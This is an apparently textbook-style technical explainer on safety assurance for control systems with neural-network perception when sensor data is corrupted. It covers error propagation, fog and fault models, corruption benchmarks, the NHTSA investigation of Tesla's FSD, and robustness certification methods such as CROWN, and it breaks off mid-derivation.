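# Safety assurance for control systems that rely on learned perception when sensor data may be corrupted

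## How a control loop with learned perception works

A feedback control system repeatedly measures what a machine is doing, compares that with what it should be doing, and issues a correction. A thermostat does this with a thermometer. An aircraft that taxis by itself must measure its distance from the centreline, and a car that brakes for an obstacle must measure its distance from the obstacle. No simple instrument measures these quantities, so designers increasingly get them from a camera or a lidar (a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses) and a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of parameters that a computer has fitted to example data.

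Neural networks misread some images even in clear weather, and rain, a failing sensor or an attacker can make the errors worse. Safety assurance means showing, with proofs, tests and a reasoned argument, that the machine is acceptably safe despite these errors. Much of the research on the reliability of neural networks is about how far the output can move when a single image changes slightly. But safety depends on where the vehicle ends up after several hundred images, and predicting that requires a model of the whole control loop.

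### Once round the loop

The plant is the physical system under control. Its state x is the few numbers, such as position and speed, that affect what it does next. Time advances in steps k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Four equations describe one pass through the loop.

$$z(k) = q(x(k), \xi(k))$$

$$\hat{x}(k) = p(z(k))$$

$$u(k) = K(\hat{x}(k))$$

$$x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))$$

The sensor q produces a reading z, such as a camera image. The reading depends on the state and on ξ, which covers everything else that affects the image, such as lighting and weather. The perception map p, a neural network, turns the reading into x̂, an estimate of the state. The controller K turns the estimate into a command u. An actuator, such as the steering gear or the brakes, carries out the command, and the plant moves to its next state according to its dynamics f and physical disturbances w, such as wind and bumps.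 The sensor then takes its next reading from this new state.

The notation mostly follows *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019), which considers a plant with well-understood dynamics and a sensor with no known model. Usually, f comes from physics, an engineer wrote K, and p is a known but very large formula. There is no formula for q, because writing one for a dashboard camera would require specifying exactly which pixels every possible street produces.

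In real systems, the network often estimates only part of the state, and ordinary instruments supply the rest. Some networks map images directly to steering commands, so p and K merge and there is no explicit x̂.

### An aircraft and a car

Two examples recur in the research literature, both of them simulations small enough to analyse completely.

In the first, a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxis down a runway at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, describe it by two numbers, the crosstrack position p (metres from the centreline, not to be confused with the perception map) and the heading error θ. The edges of the runway lie 10 m either side of the centreline. Software crops each camera image and shrinks it to 8×16 grey pixels, and the network reads those 128 numbers and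 estimates p and θ. The steering angle is then

$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat{p} - 0.44\,\hat{\theta}$$

and the aircraft moves according to

$$p \leftarrow p + v\,\Delta t \sin\theta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t \tan\phi$$

where v is the speed, Δt = 0.05 s is the time step and L = 5 m is the distance between the front and back wheels. The steering angle is in degrees, so an aircraft that believes itself 2 m off the centreline and perfectly aligned steers back at about 1.5°. The controller looks at a new image only once a second and holds its command in between, by which time the aircraft has rolled another 5 m.

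In the second example a car approaches a stationary obstacle and has to stop short of it. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, introduced it as a verification problem, and Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, give the constants. The state is the distance d and the speed v. Twenty times a second a network estimates d from a 32×32-pixel frame, and a second network combines the estimate with the true speed to choose a braking command u between 0 and 1:

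$$d \leftarrow d - v\,\Delta t, \qquad v \leftarrow v - (2.53 + 5.40\,u)\,\Delta t$$

The car slows at 2.53 m/s² with no braking and at 7.93 m/s² with full braking. From 20 m/s, full braking stops it in just over 25 m.

The two loops differ in how well they can recover from errors. An aircraft that drifts left can steer right again, but a car that brakes late cannot regain the stopping room it has lost. At 20 m/s the car travels one metre per frame, so a distance estimate that is 5 m too long can use up 5 m of stopping room before the controller reacts to the true danger.

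### Why small errors add up

When a vehicle is controlled using learned perception, an error in one estimate affects the images that later estimates depend on. A wrong estimate produces a wrong command, which moves the vehicle to the wrong place, and the next image is taken from there. By contrast, when a program that classifies photographs mistakes a cat for a dog, the error has no effect on the next photograph.

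Linear dynamics make this easy to see. Suppose x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k), the controller multiplies its estimate by a matrix K, and the estimate is off by e(k), so that x̂ = x + e. Substituting gives

$$x(k+1) = (A + BK)\,x(k) + BK\,e(k) + w(k)$$

Each error enters the state and is multiplied by A + BK at every later step. In a well-designed loop this shrinks the error, but new errors arrive before the old ones have disappeared. Suppose the loop removes a tenth of any deviation per step and each new error pushes the vehicle 10 cm sideways. If the pushes go left and right at random, the deviation is typically around 23 cm, but if they all go the same way, it grows to 1 m.

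There is little reason to expect perception errors to be random in this sense. The error depends on the image, which depends on the vehicle's position, so a network that misjudges one stretch of runway will misjudge it in every frame until the aircraft leaves that stretch. An attacker can also choose when the errors occur.

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, tried this on the taxiing aircraft with an earlier version of the steering law. With undisturbed images, the aircraft was on average 0.29 m from the centreline 20 seconds into each of 400 simulated runs, and never much more than a metre away. They then used a search program to alter every pixel slightly in each image and look for a sequence of alterations that would take the aircraft off the runway. The search found no failure when each pixel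 could change by at most 0.027 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, but with a limit of 0.028 the aircraft left the runway in 26 steps.

At a limit of 0.04, pushing the estimate the same way every time was enough to cause a failure. At 0.035, the program had to turn the aircraft right first and then swing it hard left. With a finer choice of alterations, the aircraft crossed and recrossed the centreline "like a pendulum" until it had the momentum to leave. When the researchers instead drew 5,000 random alterations at each step and used the most damaging one, the aircraft stayed within 5 m of the centreline, so this system would have passed a test with random noise.

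The simulations are small, but similar things happen with real hardware. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, applied 72 kinds of disturbance to recorded camera and lidar data, then injected those that ran fast enough into the live sensors of a full-size Volkswagen on a street with parked cars. One image filter barely changed the steering network's output on the recordings (a mean squared error of 0.10), but at its strongest setting the car collided with an obstacle near the end of the route. Simulated raindrops caused eight times as much error on the recordings, yet the car completed the route at their strongest setting. The lidar results showed a similar mismatch between offline effects and driving outcomes. Thinning out the laser points reduced detections by up to 35% without stopping the car, while a uniform noise that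 reduced them by less than 10% led to a collision.

In robotics, *BadWAM* (2026) traces many failures under image disturbance to gradual drift rather than to one bad action. In *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026), the robot policy that looked most robust on recorded data was the most fragile once its own actions determined what it saw next. Accuracy per image therefore seems to be a poor guide to the safety of the loop, whether that accuracy is high or low.

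### Safe sets and invariant sets

The safe set contains the states in which the system must stay. For the aircraft these are all states with a crosstrack position between −10 m and 10 m, and for the car all states with d greater than zero. (Dean and colleagues use the same phrase for the region where their perception map is reliable, which is a different thing.)

A system in the safe set now may not stay there. For example, an aircraft may be 9.5 m from the centreline with its nose pointing 20° outward. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) limits the steering angle to 12° either way, and at full lock the aircraft drifts another 1.4 m outward before it runs parallel to the edge. It will therefore leave the runway even with perfect perception. A car 20 m from the obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s is also in the safe set but certain to leave it.

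Safety proofs therefore rely on an invariant set, a set of states that the controlled system never leaves once inside. Formally, if x(k) is in the set, then x(k+1) is too, for every allowed physical disturbance and every allowed perception error. If the invariant set lies wholly within the safe set, proving this one-step condition shows that a system starting in it stays safe at every later step. The larger the perception error the controller must allow for, the sooner it must turn or brake, and the fewer starting states qualify. If the error is large enough, there may be no such set.

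### Two parts of the perception error

Write z for the reading the sensor would have given undisturbed, and z̃ for the reading it actually gives. The network then reports p(z̃), and the triangle inequality splits its error in two:

$$\|p(\tilde{z}) - x\| \;\le\; \|p(\tilde{z}) - p(z)\| + \|p(z) - x\|$$

The first term on the right is the disturbance-induced error, the distance the disturbance has moved the estimate, which is bounded by δ. The second is the clean-input error, the network's error on an undisturbed reading. If the first is at most 2 m and the second at most 1 m, the controller has to be safe for any estimate within 3 m of the true value.

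The split is useful because the two parts need different evidence. The disturbance-induced error is the difference between the network's own estimates with and without the disturbance, so a computer can bound it by analysing the network's arithmetic, without knowing the true state. Assessing the clean-input error requires data with known true states, because it measures how far the network's estimate is from the true state. Rober and colleagues use this split. Their method computes the range of estimates the network could give for any reading within a set pixel distance of the one it received, then widens that range by an error bound from a calibration stage after training. If both bounds hold, the true state lies inside the widened range.

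A network's average error does not bound its worst-case error. One of the braking networks that Akinwande and colleagues trained has a mean distance error of 0.38 m on images it had not seen before, but that mean does not establish how large the error is on the worst image. The designer also decides what counts as ordinary variation and what counts as a disturbance. Light rain can be included in ξ, which raises the clean-input error, or treated as a disturbance, which raises δ. Either choice is acceptable as long as the rain is accounted for in one of them.

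### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

A worst-case guarantee covers every possibility within stated limits. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) requires that the system avoid the failure states at all times, for every sequence of perception errors and physical disturbances within those limits. This is the right kind of guarantee against an attacker, because an attacker will look for the worst sequence. But the limits are an assumption that someone has to justify. Lin and colleagues point out that the limits can always be set wide enough to contain every error that will occur, though this makes the analysis more pessimistic.

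A probabilistic guarantee allows for rare exceptions. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, derive error bounds from recorded runs and show that a new run stays within them with, say, 95% probability. This guarantee requires the new run to come from the same conditions as the recorded ones, but an attacker may change those conditions.

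A percentage that applies to each image gives a much weaker guarantee than the same percentage applied to the whole run. The braking example lasts up to 238 frames. If the frames were independent, a bound that holds for 99% of them would hold throughout only about 9% of runs of that length. To be 95% sure of the whole run, the simplest method needs 99.98% on every frame, and bounds that strict tend to be too wide to be useful.

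Combining proven and statistical bounds is common and legitimate, but the result is only a statistical bound, as when a proven δ is added to a statistical bound on the clean-input error.

### Two kinds of learned sensor model

In this literature, "learned sensor model" can mean either a network that estimates the state from an image or a model that maps in the opposite direction, from state to image. Dean and colleagues use the first kind. They call their perception map, together with a bound on its errors, a virtual sensor because the controller can treat it like any other noisy instrument.

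The other, usually called a surrogate, is a network that imitates the sensor by mapping state to image. It stands in for the missing formula q during analysis. Cai and colleagues explain that nobody can define the set of all images that show a car 5 m ahead, but the set that a particular generator network produces for that distance is mathematically exact. Katz and colleagues joined such a generator to the taxiing network. The combined network takes two state variables and two extra numbers for variation in the scene, instead of 128 pixels, and existing tools can analyse it. The generated images need not be perfect, and *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) requires only that the controller respond to the generated image as it would to the real one. Industry also uses generators of this kind for testing. For example, *NVIDIA OmniDreams*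 (2026) synthesises camera views for a driving program inside a simulator, one step at a time.

An error in the reading network sends the vehicle to the wrong place. An error in the imitating network doesn't change how the vehicle behaves, but it means the proof doesn't apply to the actual vehicle.

Suppose a verifier has proved that no pixel change below some size moves the aircraft's estimate by more than δ. This bounds the effect of changes to the network's 128 inputs, but safety requires a bound on the aircraft's position, which must stay within the 10 m between the centreline and the edge. Whether the first bound leads to the second depends on the network's ordinary inaccuracy, whether the controller can handle the total error wherever the aircraft may be, whether the steering gear follows commands, and whether the weather resembles what the engineers assumed.

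## What corrupts sensor data and how much perception degrades

A proof about the control loop covers only the readings the engineer included in it. Fog, a loose camera mount and a spoofed laser pulse can all produce bad readings, but a set of readings that describes the effects of one cause well may leave out the effects of the others. Engineers therefore use different mathematical models for different causes.

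### Random noise

All sensors are slightly noisy, and cameras are noisier in the dark. The standard model is z̃ = z + η, where z is the clean reading and η is a zero-mean random number drawn anew for each pixel or laser point in every frame. This describes electronic noise well, but not a perception network's errors, which depend on what is in view.

Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, therefore model the error in the estimate instead of the noise in the image:

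$$x = \hat{x} + r(\hat{x}) + w, \qquad w \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma(\hat{x}))$$

Here r is a systematic bias and w is random scatter with variance Σ, and both can vary by state. The researchers learn them from pairs of estimated and true states. Their model can represent a network that reads 1 m too far left on one bend and is accurate everywhere else. But it has no variable for the weather, so a model fitted in sunshine may be wrong in fog. The researchers also assume that the scatter is normally distributed, which may understate how often very large errors occur.

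### Weather, glare and dirt

Bad conditions tend to change the whole image in a systematic way. The natural model is a transformation with a few adjustable parameters, such as the amount of blur or the loss of brightness. For even fog there is a textbook formula. If a pixel of brightness z shows an object at distance D, then in fog it becomes

$$\tilde{z} = e^{-\beta D} z + (1 - e^{-\beta D})\,A$$

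where β is the density of the fog and A is its own brightness. Take a dark car (z = 0.1) that is 50 m away in fog of brightness 0.8, dense enough to limit visibility to about 60 m (β = 0.05 per metre). Its pixels rise to 0.74, nearly the same as the fog around them.

That change of 0.64 is more than twenty times the 0.028 that was enough to take the taxiing aircraft off the runway. Allowing every pixel to change independently by up to 0.64 would cover fog, but it would also allow images with the car painted out, and no network could read all of those correctly. The fog formula allows only the images that some value of β can produce. It doesn't model how real fog drifts in banks, scatters headlights and leaves droplets on the lens.

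In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) write the perception system's estimate as a function of the state and a list of environmental factors, such as lighting, fog and rain. Experts have to identify the factors that matter most, so a safety guarantee based on the list does not extend to a factor they missed. In simulations of a camera-based cruise control, Miao et al. collected 45 scenarios in which the car violated its safety requirement.

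### Faults

When one camera or laser fails, its output could be almost anything. A sparse model represents this as z̃ = z + a, where a can take any value in up to s of the sensor's m channels and is zero in the rest. With s = 1, the model covers every possible failure of a single camera. The model fails when one cause affects many channels, such as when snow covers all the lenses or a power fault disables several sensors at once.

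Models of other faults must include time. A camera that freezes at step k₀ keeps delivering z̃(k) = z(k₀), and one with a delay of τ delivers z̃(k) = z(k − τ). These images are out of date, although they are sharp and a network may process them without difficulty. If the camera freezes while the braking car is travelling at 20 m/s, the error in the distance estimate grows by about 1 m per frame, and after half a second the estimate is nearly 10 m too long. If a camera and a lidar lose their common clock, their data show a moving car in two different places.

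Miscalibration is a transformation whose parameter stays fixed until someone notices the error. If a camera has turned 2° on its mount, the estimated position of an object 50 m away is off by 1.7 m, about half the width of a lane, and always in the same direction.

### Deliberate interference

For small malicious changes to an image, the usual model is a norm ball, the set of all readings within some distance ε of the true one:

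$$\|\tilde{z} - z\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

With this norm, the attacker can change every pixel independently by up to ε. Researchers favour the norm ball partly because its simple shape makes robustness certificates easier to compute. It is a poor model of a printed pattern on a road sign, which changes a few pixels a lot and is better described by a sparse model. It is also a poor model of a false lidar signal that adds an object to the scene. For that attack, it is often simpler to model the effect on what the vehicle perceives than the effect on the sensor data.

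In driving simulations reported in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), a phantom obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs. In nearly three-quarters of those cases, the obstacle lasted less than 0.3 s. Deceleration exceeded 6.5 m/s² in 29.4% of the false braking events, compared with 4.8% under baseline conditions. The time gap between vehicles then fell below 1.2 s in 38.7% of the affected runs, so the main danger was a rear-end collision.

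### What corruption benchmarks measure

Most measurements of degraded perception come from benchmarks that add synthetic corruptions to recorded driving data. Current work follows the method researchers used in 2023 to create KITTI-C and nuScenes-C from two widely used datasets. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) describes the KITTI-C procedure as training a detector on clean data, then testing it on 27 types of corruption at five levels of severity. The paper also uses a dataset with 1,500 samples from a fog chamber, which provides some check on whether synthetic fog resembles real fog.

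The score is usually mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many of the real objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. It is useful for comparing detectors but hard to turn into a safety argument. For example, *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) averages its results over all five severity levels. A detector that lost 2, 4, 6, 8 and 40 points at the five levels would show an average loss of 12 points, which would hide the 40-point loss in the worst conditions.

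The score also tolerates position errors. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) explains that nuScenes counts a detection as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of the true one, and averages the score over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. A detector that places every car 3 m too far away therefore still receives some credit. A controller needs the bound δ in metres, which cannot be calculated from a loss of mAP.

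Results for systems that combine camera and lidar depend heavily on whether one of the two stays clean. *Post Fusion* corrupts one sensor at a time. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) also applies snow, fog and motion blur to both sensors at the same severity, which is closer to real bad weather. The detector in *MambaFusion* (2026) beat the rival RoboFusion by 1.7 points in rain but trailed it by 1.9 in snow, which the paper attributes to snow degrading both sensors, so that neither can make up for the other. The detector's gains were also larger under camera noise (8.4 points) than under lidar noise (4.5), which suggests that lidar makes up for a failing camera better than a camera makes up for failing lidar.

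*SARFusion* (2026) notes that weather usually affects everything in view, while a local sensor failure may affect only some objects. Its detector therefore selects the camera, the lidar or both separately for each object. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) tests faults in which the sensors work but disagree about position or time.

Some researchers have proposed scores that better reflect how perception errors affect control. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores a false detection by how much unnecessary slowing it causes, and a missed object by how hard the vehicle must brake to avoid it. Missing a car parked beside the road therefore counts much less than missing one directly ahead.

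### Evidence from the road

The best public evidence on real glare, fog and dust comes from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, which has been investigating Tesla since October 2024. Tesla's Full Self-Driving system (FSD) steers and brakes under a driver's supervision, relying only on cameras to perceive the road. Separate software should detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

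NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD began with four crashes in reduced visibility and had identified nine by March 2026, one of them fatal. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) concludes that in the crashes reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its vision or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since developed an update to the detection software, but by its own analysis the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes.

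These findings are good evidence that the failure occurs, but they do not show how often. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting, and calculating a crash rate would also require the distance driven in poor visibility.

In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which must come before any recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). The number of vehicles covered rose from 2.4 million to an estimated 3,203,754 (NHTSA, 2026).

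NHTSA then sent Tesla a long list of questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction once it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long the driver has before the system disengages. At 20 m/s, a car travels 20 m during each second of delay. NHTSA also requested the maximum detection distance in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and counts of missed and false detections for the warning software. Such figures would be more useful for a safety case than mAP because they relate physical conditions to distances.

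NHTSA also asked Tesla why it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and requested any studies of the effect on drivers. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 questions. By early December there was no public sign of a recall or of the case closing.

Perception can be poor even when nothing disturbs the sensor data. In a separate investigation of Ford's BlueCruise, NHTSA found that limits in detecting stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night appeared to be factors in collisions. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal crashes of this kind and judged that the conditions were probably beyond the capabilities of the cars' collision-avoidance systems. Night is an ordinary driving condition, so a designer might reasonably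 count such failures as clean-input error. It is also hard to separate the effects of poor perception from those of human factors. In one of the crashes, the Ford was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, and the investigators thought that at the lower speed the systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

### Why accuracy on recordings is a poor guide

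An open-loop test runs a driving program on recorded data, so the program's outputs don't affect the data it receives next. A closed-loop test lets the outputs move the vehicle. Open-loop tests are much cheaper and could replace closed-loop tests if they gave the same results.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven driving programs. The open-loop measure, the distance between each program's planned path and the recorded path, had no significant correlation with the closed-loop driving score (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.43). UniAD had the smallest path error but the second-worst driving score, and Hydra-NeXt had the best driving score with a middling path error.

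A more sophisticated open-loop score, which includes collisions, leaving the road and progress along the route, did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight programs. The correlation for its collision component alone was only 0.45. This is weaker evidence against collision scores than it looks, because the programs differed little on that component, all scoring between 97.8 and 99.5. The closed-loop score also penalises slow driving. A program called SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight but fell from third place to fifth in the closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to excessive caution.

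These comparisons are between programs, not between clean and corrupted sensors, but the reasons for the mismatch apply to both. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives several. The most important is that a recording contains the situations a human driver got into, while in a closed-loop test the situations result from the program's own driving. Recorded traffic also does not respond to the program's actions.

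Open-loop tests may still help in comparing versions of one design, but it would be unwise to rely on their collision scores for this. Wang and colleagues cite work from Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a regular mathematical relationship within one family of networks but not across families. However, *iPad* (2025) tested 20 training checkpoints of each of two versions of one planner and found that better open-loop collision scores went with worse closed-loop driving.

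### Timing, persistence and direction

Two perception errors of the same size can have very different consequences. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) studied this by altering what a simulated car perceived as it crossed a junction without traffic lights, comparing 9,661 runs with injected errors against 8,695 without.

| Injected error | Odds of collision, relative to runs without injected errors |
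|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 |
| Blind region | 4.92 |
| Angular drift | 2.52 |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 |
| Delay | 1.81 |
| Linear drift | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

The effect of a perception error on collision risk depended on its direction and on which vehicle it involved, so error size alone would not have predicted it. Turning the perceived scene 25° to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23, while turning it to the left had no significant effect at any angle tested. A missing or phantom vehicle raised the odds about sixfold if it was the first car in the crossing traffic, and lowered them to about a quarter if it was the third. The researchers attributed this to the layout of the junction and the movement of the traffic, so the numbers would change on another road.

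How long an error persists matters because controllers keep correcting course. Suppose the taxiing aircraft's position estimate is always 1 m too far to the right. The controller steers until the estimate is zero, so the aircraft settles 1 m to the left of the centreline. If the error is instead 1 m to the left or right at random, with a new value at each one-second reading, the corrections largely cancel, and the steering equations for small angles give a typical deviation of 0.28 m.

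In the lidar simulations, a steady 20% overestimate of the distance to obstacles made the system brake 0.5 s late on average in highway scenarios, which at 30 m/s is 15 m of lost stopping room. The time to collision fell below one second in 18.7% of runs. A steady underestimate made emergency braking 46.2% more frequent and reduced the average speed in stop-and-go traffic by 8.1%. The extra braking is a nuisance and may surprise the driver behind, but it leaves more room in front.

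The length of a gap in detection can matter more than the total number of missed detections. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle and found that raising the detection rate above about 75% did not further improve collision avoidance. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short. If a network misses a quarter of the frames in ten seconds of driving at 20 m/s, the car travels at most about 2 m between detections when the misses are evenly spaced, but 50 m without seeing the obstacle when they come in a row.

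The risk from a perception failure also depends on when it happens. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) calculated the risk of failing to detect another aircraft on a possible collision course. The risk was highest when there was just enough time left to avoid the collision. After that point, detection made little difference because the aircraft would collide anyway.

Injected errors must have realistic patterns as well as realistic sizes for simulation to test safety fairly. *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (2020) compared a motion planner's behaviour on real and simulated perception outputs. An error model that accounted for the surrounding scene gave a more reliable estimate of the planner's collision rate than assuming perfect perception did.

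## Bounding how far a disturbance can move a network's output

A robustness certificate is a proof that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated set. If the set is a norm ball of radius ε around a camera image and the output is an estimate of position, the proof gives δ, the bound on the disturbance-induced error. Testing can't establish δ, because even if each of the taxiing network's 128 pixels could only go up or down by ε, there would be about 3 × 10³⁸ images to try.

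### From class labels to numbers

Most of the literature on certificates is about classifiers. A classifier computes a score for each class and reports the class with the highest score, so a certificate only has to prove that the same class keeps the highest score, even if the scores themselves change a lot.

Almost any change to the image moves a distance estimate a little, so a certificate has to bound how far it can move. A loose bound therefore matters more than it does for a classifier, where it is still good enough if it proves that the top-scoring class stays the same. If a disturbance can really move the distance estimate by only 0.5 m but the method can only prove a limit of 2 m, the controller has to allow for 2 m.

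Many verification tools only answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the estimate can exceed 21 m. An engineer can still use them to find δ by repeatedly halving the range of possible limits. Starting from a range of 8 m, six questions narrow it to 12.5 cm.

A pose consists of several numbers, such as position and heading. Bounding each one separately gives a box, which may contain combinations that the network never produces. Suppose a disturbance can move the taxiing network's position estimate by 1 m and its heading estimate by 2°. Under the steering law φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂, the box allows the steering command to move by 1.62°. But if disturbances that raise one estimate always lower the other in proportion, the command moves by only 0.14°. Treating the steering law as a final layer of the network and bounding φ directly can account for some of this dependence between the estimates.

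### Linear bound propagation

The most successful family of methods follows the whole set of possible inputs through the network at once. A tiny perception map with two inputs shows how:

$$p(z) = \mathrm{relu}(z_1 + z_2) - \mathrm{relu}(z_1 - z_2)$$

Here relu(y), the most common nonlinear step in image networks, is y when y is positive and zero otherwise. At z = (1, 0.5) the output is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Suppose each input may be off by up to 0.1, so z₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and z₂ between 0.4 and 0.6.

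Interval arithmetic is the simplest approach. The sum lies in [1.3, 1.7] and the difference in [0.3, 0.7]. Subtracting the largest difference from the smallest sum gives the lower end of the output range, 0.6, and subtracting the smallest difference from the largest sum gives the upper end, 1.4. This range is valid but too wide, because the lower end needs z₁ to be 0.9 in the sum but 1.1 in the difference.

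Simplifying the expression before computing its range avoids the mistake. Both z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ are positive throughout the box, so each relu leaves its input unchanged and the output is (z₁ + z₂) − (z₁ − z₂) = 2z₂. The exact range is therefore [0.8, 1.2], and δ is 0.2 instead of 0.4.

In a larger box, some neurons can be either positive or negative, so the output is no longer a single linear function. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which handles this by enclosing each such neuron's output between two straight lines. CROWN works in four steps.

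1. Set the input box, here the centre z₀ plus or minus ε in every coordinate.
2. Find a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the value y entering each neuron.
3. If l is negative and u is positive, replace the relu by two lines that enclose it:

$$\alpha y \;\le\; \mathrm{relu}(y) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(y - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

4. Work backwards from the output, substituting a line for each neuron. For an upper bound, use the upper line where the neuron's weight is positive and the lower line where it is negative. For a lower bound, do the reverse.

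The result is a pair of linear functions of the input that enclose the network everywhere in the box. The largest value of the upper one has a simple formula:

$$p(z) \;\le\; a^\top z + c \;\le\; a^\top z_0 + c + \varepsilon\,\|a\|_1$$

where a holds the coefficients that are left after step 4, c is the constant, and ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. The lower end of the interval follows in the same way.

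To see the lines at work, increase the uncertainty in the example to 0.5. The sum is still positive, but the difference now lies in [−0.5, 1.5], so the second relu needs lines. The upper line is 0.75y + 0.375, and α = 1 gives y as the lower line. Substituting them gives

$$0.25\,z_1 + 1.75\,z_2 - 0.375 \;\le\; p(z) \;\le\; 2z_2$$

and an output interval of [−0.25, 2]. The exact range is [0, 2], while interval arithmetic gives [−1, 2.5].

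The choice of α affects how tight the bound is. With α = 0, the upper bound in the example would have been 2.5. CROWN sets each neuron's slope by a rule, and its successor α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor search only makes the bound looser.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound closes the remaining gap by dividing the problem into cases. In the example, the second relu is the only neuron whose input can be either positive or negative. When its input is positive, the output is 2z₂, which lies in [0, 2]. When its input is negative, the output is z₁ + z₂. This case contains only readings with z₁ < z₂, and none of them gives the 2.5 that z₁ + z₂ can reach elsewhere in the box.

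*Beta-CROWN* brings this condition into the bound without a costly linear program. Since z₂ − z₁ is positive in this case, adding any non-negative multiple β of it to the output keeps an upper bound valid:

$$p(z) \;\le\; z_1 + z_2 + \beta\,(z_2 - z_1)$$

With β = 1, the right-hand side is 2z₂, which is at most 2. The same method gives a lower bound of 2z₁, which is at least 1. Together, the two cases give the exact range [0, 2]. In a real network, *Beta-CROWN* (2021) uses one multiplier for each split neuron and tunes the multipliers together with the slopes.

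The number of cases can double with each neuron that could be either active or inactive, so 20 such neurons could give about a million cases. Verifiers avoid checking most of them by splitting the most influential neurons first and dropping any case whose bounds already meet the limit. The problem is still hard in the worst case, because finding the smallest disturbance that changes a ReLU classifier's answer is NP-complete. If the verifier runs out of time, the bounds it has found are still valid but could have been tighter.

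### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz constant L limits how steeply the output can change anywhere:

$$|p(\tilde{z}) - p(z)| \;\le\; L\,\|\tilde{z} - z\|$$

Multiplying the largest amplification of each layer gives a valid L. In the example with uncertainty 0.1, each layer can amplify the largest input change by a factor of 2, so L = 4 and δ = 0.4. The true constant is 2, because no input can trigger the worst case in both layers at once. Such overestimates multiply with depth, so if each of ten layers is overestimated by a factor of two, the bound is 1,024 times too large. Zhang and colleagues note that analytical bounds of this kind can be very loose because they ignore the special form of the ReLU.

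The advantage of L is that one calculation covers every image. A CROWN certificate applies to only one image, so certifying 10,000 test images proves nothing about the next image from the camera. Designers can also limit each layer's amplification during training, which makes the product smaller, but the network may then be unable to respond sharply to small details that matter.

Some methods estimate L by sampling instead. One of these, the CLEVER score, works on large networks and reflects how robust they are, but Zhang and colleagues note that it is not a certified bound, because the samples may miss the point where the network's output changes fastest.

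### Median smoothing

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box. It runs the network on many copies of the reading, each with random noise added, and combines the answers. For a classifier, the combined answer is a majority vote. For a network that estimates a number, it can be the median, which a few wild estimates barely affect. An average would be a poor choice because one enormous estimate could move it a long way.

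Let the noise be normal with standard deviation σ in every pixel, and write m(z) for the median estimate and q_t(z) for the value that a fraction t of the noisy estimates fall below. If an attacker shifts the reading by a vector a of length at most ε, then

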